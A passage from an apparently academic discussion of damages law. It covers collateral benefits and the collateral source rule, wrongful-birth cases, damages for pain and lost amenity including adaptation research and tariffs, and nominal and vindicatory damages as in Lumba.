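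Andrews's objection is strong. Three courts examined what the building society had asked its accountants, and the first two rejected the claim before the third allowed it. The purpose of advice, like the kind of damage in *The Wagon Mound*, can be described broadly or narrowly, and the description may decide the case. But a policy choice can still have reasons. A valuer charges a fee for estimating today's price, while a lender charges interest partly for taking the risk that the price will fall. If the valuer had to bear that risk too, the lender would be insured against it without paying for the insurance.

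## Benefits that come with the loss

Besides leaving out losses that are too remote, courts have to deal with gains, because a wrong often brings its victim money or saves them an expense. An injured worker may draw a disability pension, and a shipowner whose customer backs out can hire the ship to someone else.

Claimants can normally recover only their net loss. In *Longden v. British Coal Corporation* (1997), Lord Hope said in the House of Lords that damages should leave the claimant neither worse off nor better off. But courts ignore some gains when they calculate the loss. In an example from Teng, A breaks a contract with B, which costs B £1 million in profits, and a Good Samaritan gives B £1 million to make up for it. A still owes B £1 million in damages, even though B is now no worse off than if A had kept the contract.

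Teng points out that the court here adjusts the actual side of the comparison, by pretending that B never received the gift, whereas in *Baker v Willoughby* it adjusted the world without the wrong. The true loss is K − N, the claimant's position without the wrong less the actual position. A court that ignores a gain of G awards K − (N − G), which is G more than the true loss. A gain the claimant would have had anyway is part of both K and N, so it makes no difference. Teng thinks each of these adjustments needs its own justification, just as a curated counterfactual does.

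### Avoidable and avoided loss

Claimants cannot recover a loss they could have avoided by taking reasonable steps. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 100 for wheat and the seller fails to deliver it. She could buy the same wheat elsewhere the next day for 110, but she waits and buys at 150. She recovers 10, not 50. Lawyers call this the duty to mitigate, although nobody can sue her for neglecting it. The court assesses her damages as if she had bought at 110, again replacing her actual position with an imagined one. The usual justification is that the rule encourages people to help themselves.

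If the claimant takes reasonable steps to reduce the loss, the defendant pays the cost of those steps, even if they fail, but doesn't pay for any loss they avoid. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *British Westinghouse Electric and Manufacturing Co. v. Underground Electric Railways Co* (1912). Westinghouse had agreed to supply eight steam turbines and their generators for £250,000, to power what are now the Circle and District lines of the London Underground.

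In *British Westinghouse revisited*, Dyson (2012) reconstructs the figures from the original records. The contract allowed the turbines 17.7 pounds of steam per kilowatt-hour of electricity, but tests in 1908 showed that they used 14 to 24 per cent more. The railway company estimated that running them until they wore out would cost it £237,728 in extra coal. Instead it bought new turbines from another maker, Parsons, for £78,226 and claimed that sum from Westinghouse, plus the cost of the extra coal it had already burned.

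The lower courts awarded the price of the new Parsons turbines because buying them had saved Westinghouse from a much larger claim. But the new turbines were better than the ones Westinghouse had promised, and saved the railway about £20,000 a year compared with turbines that met the contract. They cost £78,226, so the savings covered their price within four years. The House of Lords held that the arbitrator had to balance the savings against the price.

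Lord Haldane said that such a gain counts if it results from a sensible business response to the breach, even one the claimant had no duty to make. He relied on *Staniforth v Lyall* (1830), in which a chartered ship sailed to New Zealand for a cargo that was not there. The captain came home by way of Batavia and earned more than the original voyage would have brought. The owner had to give credit for those earnings.

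Dyson doubts that the railway company could ever have recovered the £237,728, since nobody could reasonably burn that much extra coal to avoid spending £78,226. He thinks the case concerns only the net cost of a reasonable replacement. He also asks why the savings didn't reduce the £43,260 that the company claimed for extra coal burned before the new turbines arrived. Westinghouse had conceded this, but it is hard to see why a court that balances gains against losses should leave out the earlier losses.

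### The sale of the *New Flamenco*

The UK Supreme Court's *Globalia Business Travel S.A.U. v Fulton Shipping Inc of Panama* (2017), usually called *The New Flamenco*, concerned a cruise ship. In June 2007 the charterers agreed to hire it for two more years, until November 2009. They then denied having agreed and returned it in October 2007. The owners could not find another two-year charter, so they sold the ship for $23,765,000. The financial crisis followed, and by November 2009 the ship would have been worth only $7 million.

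The High Court's *Fulton Shipping Inc. of Panama v Globalia Business Travel SAU* (2014) records that the owners claimed €7,558,375 in lost profits, after deducting $5,145,000 (about €3.5 million) for the fall in the ship's resale value. Before that deduction, they put the lost profits at about €11 million. The arbitrator found that the ship's value had fallen by $16,765,000 (about €11.25 million). The table uses these figures and the arbitrator's exchange rate, and leaves out interest.

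| | Charter performed, ship kept to November 2009 | Charter broken, ship sold in October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the two years | €11.0 million | nothing |
| Value of the ship or sale price | €4.7 million | €15.9 million |
| Total | €15.7 million | €15.9 million |

So even on the owners' own estimate of their profits, the breach left them slightly better off. The arbitrator credited the charterers with the whole fall in value, which wiped out the claim. The High Court disagreed with the arbitrator, the Court of Appeal agreed with him, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the High Court's decision. The arbitrator had held the owners to the $5,145,000 credit they originally conceded, but they did not have to give credit for the other $11.6 million.

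Lord Clarke reasoned that the breach had not caused the benefit. The breach cost the owners two years' income, but it did not make them sell the ship. They could have sold it during the charter or kept it afterwards, and they chose when to sell at their own risk. If the ship had gone up in value after the sale, they could not have claimed the increase from the charterers. The sale also did not mitigate the loss, because selling a ship does not replace the income from hiring it out.

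This is hard to accept as a statement about but-for causation, because the arbitrator had found that the breach "clearly" caused the need to sell. Rainey (2017), in *Coincidentally Collateral or Causally Connected?*, finds it odd to hold that such a finding did not establish causation in law. The judges also refused to require that a benefit be of the same kind as the loss, yet their point about replacing income seems to depend on a difference in kind. Rainey answers that such a difference can be evidence that the breach did not cause the benefit.

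The argument about a rising market is much better. If the owners bore the risk that the ship would be worth more in 2009, it is fair that they profit when she was worth less. This argument depends on how the parties had divided the risks, as does the reason a valuer does not pay for a fall in property prices. It also distinguishes *Staniforth v Lyall*, where the owner earned the extra money by using the ship during the period for which the charterers had hired her.

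### A loan repaid with the owner's money

Eleven weeks earlier, the same five judges had taken into account a benefit that in effect came from the claimant's own money. In the UK Supreme Court's *Lowick Rose LLP v Swynson Ltd and another* (2017), the company Swynson had lent £15 million for the purchase of an American medical equipment business after accountants carelessly failed to report that the business was short of working capital. Swynson later lent another £1.75 million and then £3 million to try to rescue it.

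In December 2008 Swynson's owner, Michael Hunt, personally lent the borrower £18.663 million to repay the first two loans. He did this partly to save tax. The borrower eventually became insolvent, leaving Hunt with the loss. Swynson sued the accountants, but the court held that the borrower's repayment had made good Swynson's loss on those two loans. Hunt had no claim of his own because the accountants owed him no duty.

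If Hunt had lent the money to Swynson instead, the court would have ignored the loan. The accountants therefore avoided most of the claim because of how Hunt moved his own money. The result is still easier to defend than *The New Flamenco*, even though it looks like a windfall. The loss was the unpaid debt, and the borrower had since paid it. Hunt had also chosen to invest through a separate company, so he could hardly ask the court to overlook that separation when it worked against him.

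### Insurance, gifts and pensions

Lawyers use the term "collateral benefits" for gains that courts ignore. Lord Sumption explained in *Swynson* that an insurance payment counts as the claimant's own money because the claimant paid for it through premiums. Courts ignore gifts for a different reason. In *Parry v Cleaver* (1969), Lord Reid thought it would be "revolting" if the generosity of a victim's friends benefited only the wrongdoer.

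Parry, a policeman, was injured in a road accident and had to leave the force on a disability pension. By three to two, the House of Lords ignored this pension in calculating his lost earnings up to police retirement age. After that age he would have had a full police pension, so the judges deducted the disability pension from it to calculate his loss. Suppose a worker who can no longer work loses wages of 20,000 a year, receives a disability pension of 6,000 a year, and would have had a full retirement pension of 10,000 a year. He recovers 20,000 a year before retirement age, although his net loss is 14,000, and 4,000 a year after it.

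The claimant in *Longden* was a colliery deputy who had retired injured at 37. British Coal argued that the disability pension he would receive before he was 60 should reduce his claim for the retirement pension he would lose afterwards. By its figures, this would have left nothing of the claim. The House of Lords rejected the argument and deducted only £1,630 from his damages for the lost pension. He had received a lump sum of £10,186 on leaving, and £1,630 was the part that related to the years after 60.

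When assessing damages, judges have ignored disability pensions even when the employer who caused the injury had helped to fund them, but they deduct sick pay. The distinction seems rather weak because an employee earns both by working, although one can say that a worker earns a pension over many years while sick pay only continues his wages.

American courts apply a similar but broader principle called the collateral source rule. A defendant gets no credit for payments the victim receives from an outside source, such as a health insurer, and usually may not tell the jury about them. The American Law Institute's new Restatement on tort remedies covers these payments and other offsetting benefits in separate sections.

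Suppose an injured pedestrian has a medical bill of 10,000, which her insurer pays.

| | Pedestrian receives in all | Driver pays | Insurer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court deducts the insurance money | 10,000 | nothing | 10,000 |
| Court ignores it, and the insurer cannot reclaim it | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Court ignores it, and the insurer reclaims it | 10,000 | 10,000 | nothing |

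Critics of the collateral source rule object to the second outcome because she collects twice for one bill. Its defenders reply that a careless driver should not benefit from her prudence in buying insurance. This is a good argument against the first outcome, but it doesn't show that she should keep both sums, because she paid premiums to have her bills covered and the insurer covered them. The argument is stronger for accident policies that pay a fixed sum whatever the injury costs, since people may buy those to have extra money after an injury.

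The deterrence argument is that if courts deducted the victim's insurance money from damages, injuring an insured person would cost the driver less than injuring an uninsured one, and he would have too little reason to take care. His own liability insurance weakens this incentive, but an insurer can still charge careless drivers more.

The third outcome addresses both concerns. It usually happens through subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a claim take over the policyholder's rights against the wrongdoer. The drawback is the expense of a second dispute, often between two insurance companies. Subrogation can also fail when the wrongdoer helped pay for the policy. In *Mark Rowlands Ltd v Berni Inns Ltd and others*, reported in the Estates Gazette, tenants who had contributed to the premiums carelessly burned down the building. The Court of Appeal held that the landlord could not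 recover from them after its insurer had paid in full, because the policy was meant to benefit the tenants too.

Legislatures have changed the rule in many American states. New York courts deduct many insurance payments, but credit the claimant with two years of past premiums and the future cost of keeping the insurance. In California, a doctor sued for malpractice can tell the jury what the patient's insurer paid. If the doctor does so, the insurer cannot reclaim the money. Britain has chosen something like the third outcome for state benefits. Under a 1997 statute, the defendant repays the state for benefits the victim received for the injury, generally up to five years' worth, and deducts them from damages for the same kind of loss.

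### Medical bills that nobody paid in full

American hospitals often bill far more than insurers have agreed to pay. After a truck hit Rebecca Howell's car, her medical bills came to about $190,000. Her insurer settled the bills for about $60,000 under its agreements with the hospital and doctors. In *Howell v Hamilton Meats* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that she could recover only the smaller sum for these expenses.

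The court kept the collateral source rule, so the defendant still had to pay the $60,000 that Howell's insurer had covered. But neither Howell nor the insurer had ever owed the remaining $130,000 of the bill, so the court treated that sum as no loss, rather than as a loss that someone else had paid for. Courts in Illinois and Wisconsin have allowed claimants to rely on the full bill.

One argument for awarding the full bill is that insured patients get the discount in return for their premiums. Another is that an uninsured person with the same injuries might recover three times as much as Howell. That difference is uncomfortable, but the court seems right about what Howell lost. Few patients pay the list price, so it is poor evidence even of what the treatment was worth.

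### Gains to a different interest

The older American Restatement of Torts lets a defendant deduct a benefit only from damages for harm to the same interest, and only so far as this is fair. If a libel makes an actor notorious and brings him more work, his extra income does not reduce the damages for harm to his reputation. The rule would not help Feinberg's taxi passenger, whose broken leg saved his life, if his health and survival count as a single interest. *Parry* has a similar effect because it deducts a pension only from damages for a lost pension.

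The rule on such benefits is hardest to apply when a healthy child is born after a failed sterilisation. In *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board* (1999), a couple with four children had a fifth after relying on careless advice that the husband's vasectomy had worked. All five judges in the House of Lords refused to award the roughly £100,000 cost of raising her, though most allowed the mother damages for the pregnancy and birth.

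The judges gave different reasons. Lord Hope thought the parents' net loss could not be calculated, because nobody could value the benefits of having the child. Lord Steyn thought most commuters on the London Underground would consider it wrong to compensate parents for a healthy child. Lord Hope's reason does not naturally lead to awarding nothing, since courts put figures on pain and other things that have no price. The couple had also decided before the pregnancy that they did not want the costs and benefits of another child.

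In 1977, Minnesota's highest court tried to calculate the net loss by allowing parents to recover the cost of raising the child minus the value of the child's help and company. This approach follows the ordinary rule most closely, but parents can recover more by testifying that they get little joy from their child.

In *Cattanach v Melchior* (2003), the High Court of Australia avoided that problem. It upheld, by four to three, an award of about A$105,000 for the cost of raising a healthy boy, with no deduction for the pleasure he would bring. Justices McHugh and Gummow compared the parents to an injured miner, whose damages for lost earnings are not reduced for the time he now has to sit in the sun with a newspaper.

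The comparison is persuasive if the loss is only the money the parents will spend. The dissenting judges doubted that a court could separate that spending from the rest of family life. But parents have to buy their child's food however much they love the child, and the doctor's carelessness caused that expense. Courts that refuse the award therefore need a reason for excluding this loss, and Lord Steyn at least tried to give one. Queensland, New South Wales and South Australia soon passed statutes preventing parents from recovering the ordinary costs of raising a healthy child.

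## Pain, lost amenity and enjoyment of life

A miner whose injury stops him working has lost wages, but he may also be in pain and may never dance again. Lawyers call the pain and lost enjoyment non-pecuniary loss. The baseline for both kinds of loss is his life without the injury, but non-pecuniary loss has no market price for the court to use. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hassam and another v Rabot and another* (2024), Lord Burrows accepted that money can never be the precise equivalent of such a loss.

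In Teng's terms, the comparator is fairly easy to identify here, but the currency and the measure are hard. Pain and suffering means physical pain and mental distress. Loss of amenity means being unable to do things one would otherwise have done. (The award for the shallow pool in *Ruxley* was also for lost amenity, though in contract.) Hedonic loss, an American term, means enjoying life less. A pianist who loses a finger may be in pain for a month and unable to play for forty years, yet after a while enjoy life as much as before. English courts award one sum for pain, suffering and loss of amenity together, while some American courts allow a separate sum for lost enjoyment.

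### Three accounts of the loss

The loss can be seen as what the claimant feels, or as the lost ability itself, whatever the claimant feels about losing it. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a third view in *Andrews v Grand & Toy* (1978), where a road accident had paralysed a young man. Justice Dickson thought there was "no medium of exchange for happiness", so he asked what money could still do for the claimant. Under this functional approach, damages pay for things that make life more bearable, beyond the care the defendant already has to fund.

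The three accounts differ most over a claimant who is unconscious. In *Wise v Kaye* (1961), the English Court of Appeal upheld an award of £15,000 to a young woman who had not woken since her accident and was not expected to. The question reached the House of Lords two years later. LawTeacher's *H West & Son Ltd v Shepherd* (2019) recounts that a lorry had knocked down the claimant, leaving her paralysed in all four limbs and able to communicate only by tiny eye movements. She was expected to live about five years.

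In *West (H.) & Son Ltd v Shephard* (1963), a majority of the House of Lords upheld an award of £17,500. Lord Morris said that money "cannot renew a physical frame that has been battered and shattered", and that courts could only award reasonable sums and treat similar injuries alike. In the majority's view, losing a leg is a serious deprivation whatever the claimant's state of mind, so being unaware of the loss does not reduce it.

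Lord Reid, dissenting, thought an ordinary man cares much less about the leg than about the disruption of his daily life. In his view, someone who feels none of that disruption should therefore get less than someone who lives with it every day, but should still get something. He also agreed that a brave man who makes light of his disability should not get less for his courage. He could make that concession because he considered what a person has lost as well as what he must feel about it, though he usually gave the feelings more weight.

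English law has kept the majority's rule. In *Lim Poh Choo v Camden and Islington Area Health Authority* (1979), minor surgery had left a senior doctor with severe brain damage and barely aware of her surroundings. The House of Lords upheld the £20,000 awarded for pain, suffering and lost amenity, a small part of a trial award that Hansard (1977) records as £243,309. Lord Scarman thought only Parliament should now change the rule.

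New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *McDougald v Garber* (1989). Emma McDougald had been in a coma since doctors deprived her of oxygen during a caesarean section. The court held that she could recover for lost enjoyment only if she had some awareness, because money she could neither use nor know about would not compensate her. It also refused to let juries award a separate sum for lost enjoyment on top of pain and suffering. In *Skelton v Collins* (1966), the High Court of Australia had already declined to follow *West* and thought that a permanently unconscious man should get only a modest sum. The functional approach leads to a similar result, since money can do little to comfort someone in a coma.

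An obvious objection to these rulings is that a defendant pays less if the injury is so severe that the victim never regains consciousness. Lord Reid replied that damages are meant to compensate, not to punish, and that defendants already pay less when an injury leaves the victim only a year or two to live.

If the question is how far the claimant is from the life she would have had, the *West* majority must be right, since few people have lost more than Mrs Shephard. Lord Reid's better point is that the money does her no good and will mostly go to her heirs. English law accepts that point when the loss is life itself. As the UK Supreme Court noted in *CCC*, Parliament abolished damages in 1982 for the lost years of life themselves, but not for the earnings lost in those years. Claimants can still be compensated for the distress of knowing that their lives will be shorter, but an unconscious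 person doesn't feel that distress. It is odd that an unconscious person can nevertheless recover damages for lost amenity.

### Getting used to a disability

If the loss is one of happiness, it matters whether the happiness returns. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They interviewed 22 people who had won large sums in the Illinois lottery, 22 people from the same neighbourhoods, and 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents within the past year. Each person rated their happiness from 0 to 5.

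| | Happiness before | Happiness now | Expected happiness in a few years | Pleasure in everyday activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Neighbours | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

In this study, paralysed people were more than a full point less happy than lottery winners, though people often cite it as showing that the two groups were equally happy. The researchers were surprised that the paralysed people were still above the middle of the scale. The study was tiny, and it compared different people at one moment, so it could not show anyone adapting.

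Later researchers used panel surveys, which question the same people every year and so record how they felt before they became disabled. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans for about seven years both before and after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for somewhat shorter periods. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered very little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) used the same British survey and found more recovery, estimating that 30 to 50 per cent of the initial fall disappears, with less recovery from severe disabilities.

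How far people adapt to a disability would matter a good deal to an award based on happiness. Suppose a jury values the lost enjoyment at 10,000 a year for thirty years. With no adaptation, the total is 300,000. If 40 per cent of the loss disappears after the second year, the total is 188,000 (two years at 10,000 and 28 at 6,000). The evidence does not settle which figure is closer, but it counts against the idea that people generally adapt completely to a serious disability.

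In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (2007), Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger argue that courts should stop awarding hedonic damages for disability. They say that juries, made up mostly of people without disabilities, greatly overestimate how unhappy disabled people are. The awards make this mistake worse because they encourage claimants to present their lives as ruined, and the verdicts then publicly reinforce the view that disability is a tragedy. Bagenstos and Schlanger also attribute much of the enjoyment disabled people lose to inaccessible buildings and prejudice rather than to the injury. They do not object to damages for physical pain, medical care or lost income.

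Cass Sunstein, in *Illusory Losses* (2008), accepts much of the psychology but argues that a woman who can no longer walk has lost a capability, which is a real loss even if she is as happy as before. Perry made a similar point about the abducted model, who lost the option of entering the pageant. Sunstein would have juries compensate lost capability openly instead of guessing at unhappiness. He also thinks juries probably undervalue conditions people don't get used to, such as chronic pain or ringing in the ears.

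I find the capability argument stronger on whether there is a loss. It fits the baseline, since without the injury the woman could have chosen whether to walk, and it explains why the brave man should not be paid less. Bagenstos and Schlanger can still argue that the size of her loss depends on whether the buildings around her have ramps. Like lost happiness, a lost capability has no price, so the argument does not help a court choose a sum.

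### English scales and tariffs

English judges set damages for pain and lost amenity mainly by looking at earlier awards. In *Heil v Rankin* (2000), the Court of Appeal explained that the scale represents what judges consider fair, just and reasonable, taking account of claimants, defendants and society as a whole. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended raising most awards by at least half. The court raised the highest by about a third, tapering to no increase for awards below £10,000. It said the aim was still full compensation, but this is difficult to check because judges also decide what counts as full.

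Since 1992, a set of Guidelines, now published by the Judicial College, has summarised past awards as brackets. Temple Garden Chambers' *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026) dates the current edition to 9 April 2026. Keoghs' *Judicial College Guidelines 18th edition* (2026), a law firm's note, gives these brackets and says they do not bind the courts.

| Injury | Bracket |
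|---|---|
| Tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) | £428,850 to £533,720 |
| Very severe brain damage | £372,570 to £533,720 |
| Paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) | £289,420 to £375,540 |
| Loss of one leg below the knee | £129,440 to £175,690 |

The judge chooses a figure within the bracket according to the claimant's circumstances, such as how long the pain lasted or whether she had to give up a sport. If she has several injuries, the judge values each, adds them up, and then considers whether the total counts the same suffering twice. For example, a sore neck and a sore knee both count because she would have had neither without the accident, but if both kept her awake on the same night, that lost sleep should count only once.

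For most whiplash injuries in cars, Parliament has replaced this scale with a fixed tariff that depends on how long the symptoms last. It wanted to discourage false and exaggerated claims and so lower insurance premiums. Under the original 2021 tariff, an injury lasting up to three months was worth £240, against £2,450 under the Guidelines. For accidents from 31 May 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *The Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) raised this to £275, and the top figure, for 18 to 24 months, from £4,215 to £4,830. Scott (2026), in *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*, notes that it is unclear whether the tariff covers an accident that worsens an existing bad back. Seventeen months of symptoms could be worth roughly £3,000 if it does, or £5,750 to £10,420 if it does not.

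*Hassam* concerned people with both whiplash and other injuries. Mr Rabot's neck and back injuries were worth £1,390 on the tariff, and his knee injuries were worth £2,500 at common law. The insurers' side argued that he should get the tariff sum, with something more for his knees only if they had caused him different suffering. The claimants mainly argued that the two sums should simply be added. The UK Supreme Court told judges to add them and then make a rough deduction for overlap, which gave Mr Rabot £3,100 instead of £3,890.

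The deduction must never leave claimants with less than they would have received for their other injuries alone. Otherwise, Lord Burrows observed, a defendant might try to prove that the claimant had whiplash while the claimant denied it. The solution is sensible, but whiplash hurts as much as it did before 2021, and the need for such a rule confirms that the tariff does not measure loss.

### American juries and caps

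American juries have no comparable scale. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, quotes a Massachusetts instruction on fatal accidents that tells jurors to rely on their common sense and conscience, and compares it to a homeless person inviting someone to his house and telling him to use common sense to find it. He also reports wide variation in awards. In 28 motor accident cases from a 1996 survey that included a claim for a death, the median award was $927,125 and the average over $2.1 million, because a few awards were enormous. (These sums include financial losses.)

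Many US states limit what a jury can award for non-pecuniary loss. California capped it at $250,000 in medical negligence cases from 1975. Under a later statute, the basic limit for a patient who survives is $470,000 in 2026 and will reach $750,000 in 2033. Courts in several other states have struck down such caps as unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Canada set a cap in *Andrews* of C$100,000 in 1978 money, partly because it feared awards on the American scale.

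A cap on damages for pain and suffering makes awards more predictable, but it undercompensates the people with the worst injuries. Under a limit of 250,000, someone whose suffering a jury values at 200,000 recovers the full amount, while someone whose suffering it values at 1 million recovers a quarter. A cap also disadvantages children and retired people more, because they have few lost earnings to claim.

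Feldman (2005), in *Loss*, attacks the distinction between "economic" and "noneconomic" losses on which damages caps rest. She argues that economists have never divided losses of welfare this way, and that the label "noneconomic" only makes some losses sound trivial. This goes a little too far, because a hospital bill states an amount of money, unlike a year of pain. But she is right that this difference doesn't show which loss is greater. The lack of a market price is a reason to assess damages for pain on a scale, but a poor reason to cap them.

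### Deriving the loss from the risk

Cooter proposes to base damages on how people behave before any harm occurs. No sum would make loving parents indifferent to the death of their child, but the same parents decide how much to spend on car seats and smoke alarms, and so put a price on small risks of that death.

Cooter borrows a formula that Judge Learned Hand used to define carelessness. Let B be the cost of a precaution, p the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is careless if B is less than p × L. Cooter starts from a precaution that most people agree is just about worth taking, so that B = p × L, and solves for the loss, L = B/p. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the damages for a death are $100 ÷ (1/10,000), or $1 million.

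In another of his examples, an employer accidentally exposes a worker to a chemical that raises his risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 to 2 per cent. The worker would have paid $15,000 to avoid this, so if he dies of the cancer the damages are $15,000 ÷ 0.01, or $1.5 million. A hundred such workers would together have paid $1.5 million to avoid the exposure, which can be expected to kill one of them. An employer who expects to pay that sum for the death will spend as much on preventing the exposure as the workers would have wanted.

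The same arithmetic can test the English brackets. Leaving aside lost earnings and the cost of care, a top award of £533,720 for tetraplegia implies that a reasonable person would pay only about £53 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of it. Many people would surely pay more. Cooter likewise thought that American awards for fatal road accidents were typically less than half what his method would produce.

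The economist Kip Viscusi, who has estimated such values, objects to using them for damages because they would give victims too much insurance. People insure against events that leave them needing money, and few parents insure a child's life. If drivers must pay millions for each death, everyone's premiums rise to fund coverage that most parents would not have chosen to buy. Cooter replies that people should be able to sell their right to sue in advance and spend the money while their children are alive. The law mostly forbids such sales. The proposal may work in theory, but it is hard to imagine many parents using it.

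Richer families spend more on safety, so damages based on each family's own spending would be higher for the death of a richer family's child. Cooter prefers a fairly uniform figure. A deeper problem is that his method compares a person facing a risk with the same person without it, whereas the claimant in court has already suffered the harm. The method is therefore a good guide to what injurers should pay if the aim is prevention, but it does not show, and Cooter does not claim, that $1.5 million makes up for a death.

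### Fair and full compensation

Goldberg (2006), in *Two Conceptions of Tort Damages*, doubts that courts should try to measure the loss exactly. He argues that the word "injury" once meant a wrong done to someone, and only later came to mean the harm they suffered. On the older view, which he finds in William Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries* on English law, the victim of a tort is entitled to "satisfaction" from the wrongdoer, and the jury decides what is fair by considering both how badly the defendant behaved and how much harm he did. Blackstone wrote that jurors could set damages as they pleased in some cases, but for lost property or a broken contract he tended to treat the value of the thing as the guide.

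Goldberg traces the change through two Pennsylvania cases about ships. In 1786 the court cut what a ship's master owed his employers by about two-thirds, after one judge suggested that the court could consider how careless he had been. In 1800 the same judge told a jury that compensation should normally equal the injury, by which he seems to have meant the loss. Goldberg suggests that the rule for damaged property then spread to torts in general, perhaps because judges wanted firmer control over juries.

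A jury that awards less than the loss out of sympathy for the defendant is disobeying the law if the standard is full compensation, but may be doing its job if the standard is fair compensation. Fair compensation would also change the thin-skull rule, so that a jury could make the defendant pay for an unexpectedly severe injury but the claimant would not be entitled to recover the full loss.

Goldberg's account suits pain and lost amenity better than it suits wages, because these losses have no true figure that a jury could get wrong. The language of fair, just and reasonable sums in *Heil v Rankin* is closer to Blackstone's approach than to an accounting calculation. But English judges do not normally let the defendant's behaviour affect this part of the award, with good reason. Otherwise, two people with the same broken leg and the same pain would receive different sums because one driver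 was drunk and the other merely tired.

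## Damages for wrongs that cause no loss

Some wrongs leave the claimant no worse off, which is different from causing a loss that is hard to price, such as the pain of a broken leg. In 1914 the judge Lord Shaw imagined a man who takes an idle horse from a stable without asking, rides it and returns it unharmed, perhaps even better for the exercise. *As if it had never happened* (Ripstein, 2007) gives the example of someone who cuts across a neighbour's lawn.

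The ordinary formula gives neither owner anything, because both are as well off as they would have been without the wrong. But the rider and the walker have done something only the owner could permit. A court can award a token sum to recognise the wrong, award more because the right is important, or make the defendant pay for what he took or gained.

### Nominal damages

In *Ashby v White* (1703), a constable in Aylesbury refused to let a cobbler vote in a parliamentary election. The candidates the cobbler supported won anyway. A jury awarded him £5, but three of the four judges of the Queen's Bench rejected his claim. Chief Justice Holt dissented, arguing that "every injury imports a damage" even if it costs the victim nothing, and the House of Lords agreed with him.

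A claimant who proves trespass, false imprisonment or breach of contract can always recover at least nominal damages, because these wrongs don't require any loss. Negligence requires damage, so a driver who carelessly speeds past a pedestrian and just misses her doesn't owe her even nominal damages.

In the United States, a claim for nominal damages can keep a lawsuit alive. In *Uzuegbunam v Preczewski* (2021), officials at a public college in Georgia had stopped a student from speaking about his Christian faith, even in a zone the college had set aside for speech. After he sued, the college dropped its rules and he graduated, so only his claim for nominal damages remained. Federal courts can decide a case only if the judgment could give the claimant some redress. The US Supreme Court held by eight to one that a dollar was enough redress for a completed violation of his rights, relying partly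 on Holt's argument. Chief Justice Roberts objected that such awards would have judges giving advice on the law when no live dispute remained.

Nominal damages have no baseline because they don't measure anything, and they don't increase with the importance of the right infringed. In *Carey v Piphus*, a pupil suspended without a hearing could recover at most one dollar if the suspension was justified.

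### A secret detention policy

The UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) concerned a much more serious wrong. In April 2006 the public learned that the government had released 1,013 foreign prisoners without first considering whether to deport them. The Home Secretary lost his job over the scandal. The government kept its published presumption that it would release foreign prisoners while it arranged their deportation, but secretly adopted a near-total ban on release. Between December 2006 and July 2008 it released only 15.

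Lawyers in the Home Office soon warned that the secret policy might be unlawful, but officials kept it hidden for more than two years and told caseworkers to give other reasons for detaining people. Kadian Mighty, a Jamaican who had served a sentence for a drug offence, was detained for about two years and two months. Walumba Lumba, a Congolese man who had served a sentence for wounding, was detained for more than four years.

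The government argued that it would have detained both men under the published policy anyway. The judges held, by six to three, that this was no defence to false imprisonment, because the government had to justify the decision it had actually made. But Lord Dyson, in the lead judgment, accepted the argument on damages. Since both men would inevitably have been detained, they had lost nothing, and each received £1.

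The Court of Appeal had once taken a different view in a case where police officers should have reviewed a suspect's detention by 5.25 am but did so only at 7.45. A prompt review would have kept him in custody, yet the court let him keep £500 in damages. It reasoned that the wrong was the detention, so without the wrong he would have been free for those two hours and twenty minutes. Lord Dyson thought this was a mistake, because without the wrong the officers would have reviewed the detention on time and the man would have stayed in his cell. In Glanville Williams's terms, the Court of Appeal eliminated the detention, while Lord Dyson substituted a lawful one.

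Lord Dyson's comparison is more realistic, but it means that detainees' damages depend on how easily the state could have detained them lawfully. (In *Hemmati*, the court later refused to let the government rely on a law it had not yet made.)

### Whether £1 was enough

According to the official summary published by the National Archives, Lord Hope, Lord Walker and Lady Hale dissented on the £1 award. They were three of the six judges who had found false imprisonment, so the majority for £1 consisted of the other three and the three judges who thought there had been no tort.

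Lady Hale accepted that the law can hardly compensate people for liberty they would never have enjoyed. But she thought it should be able to mark a serious wrong without compensating the victim or punishing the wrongdoer. The House of Lords had done something similar in *Rees v Darlington*, where it refused a mother the cost of raising a child born after a failed sterilisation but awarded her a fixed £15,000. Lady Hale suggested £500 for each man and Lord Walker £1,000. Lord Hope would have chosen a lower figure but did not object to £1,000.

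Such awards, known as vindicatory damages, already exist in several Caribbean countries with written constitutions. In one Bahamian case, a victim of police misconduct received $100,000 for the violation of constitutional rights, on top of $180,000 for the torts.

Lord Dyson called vindicatory damages an "unruly horse". He reasoned that if these men could have them, so could anyone the state had wrongly struck or detained, and he saw no clear reason to limit them to wrongs by the state. Lord Collins thought they were close to punishment, and that a declaration or a nominal sum could vindicate a right by itself. All the judges who found a tort had already refused to award punitive damages. Lord Dyson did so partly because the accused officials had not had the chance to answer the allegations in evidence. Lord Kerr thought vindicatory damages might be available in a few cases where a declaration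 would not be emphatic enough, but that the judgment had exposed these failures thoroughly.

The majority's reasoning is convincing as an account of compensation, but the dissenters did not claim to be compensating anyone. It is less convincing on deterrence, because the two men's damages totalled £2 after more than two years of concealment. However, the government still faced substantial claims from anyone it would have released under the published policy.

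Ireland's Supreme Court took a different view in 2022. According to *Damages and the essence of false imprisonment*, a commentary on that decision, Justice Hogan thought that nominal awards in such cases would "seriously devalue" the tort and that victims should generally receive substantial damages.

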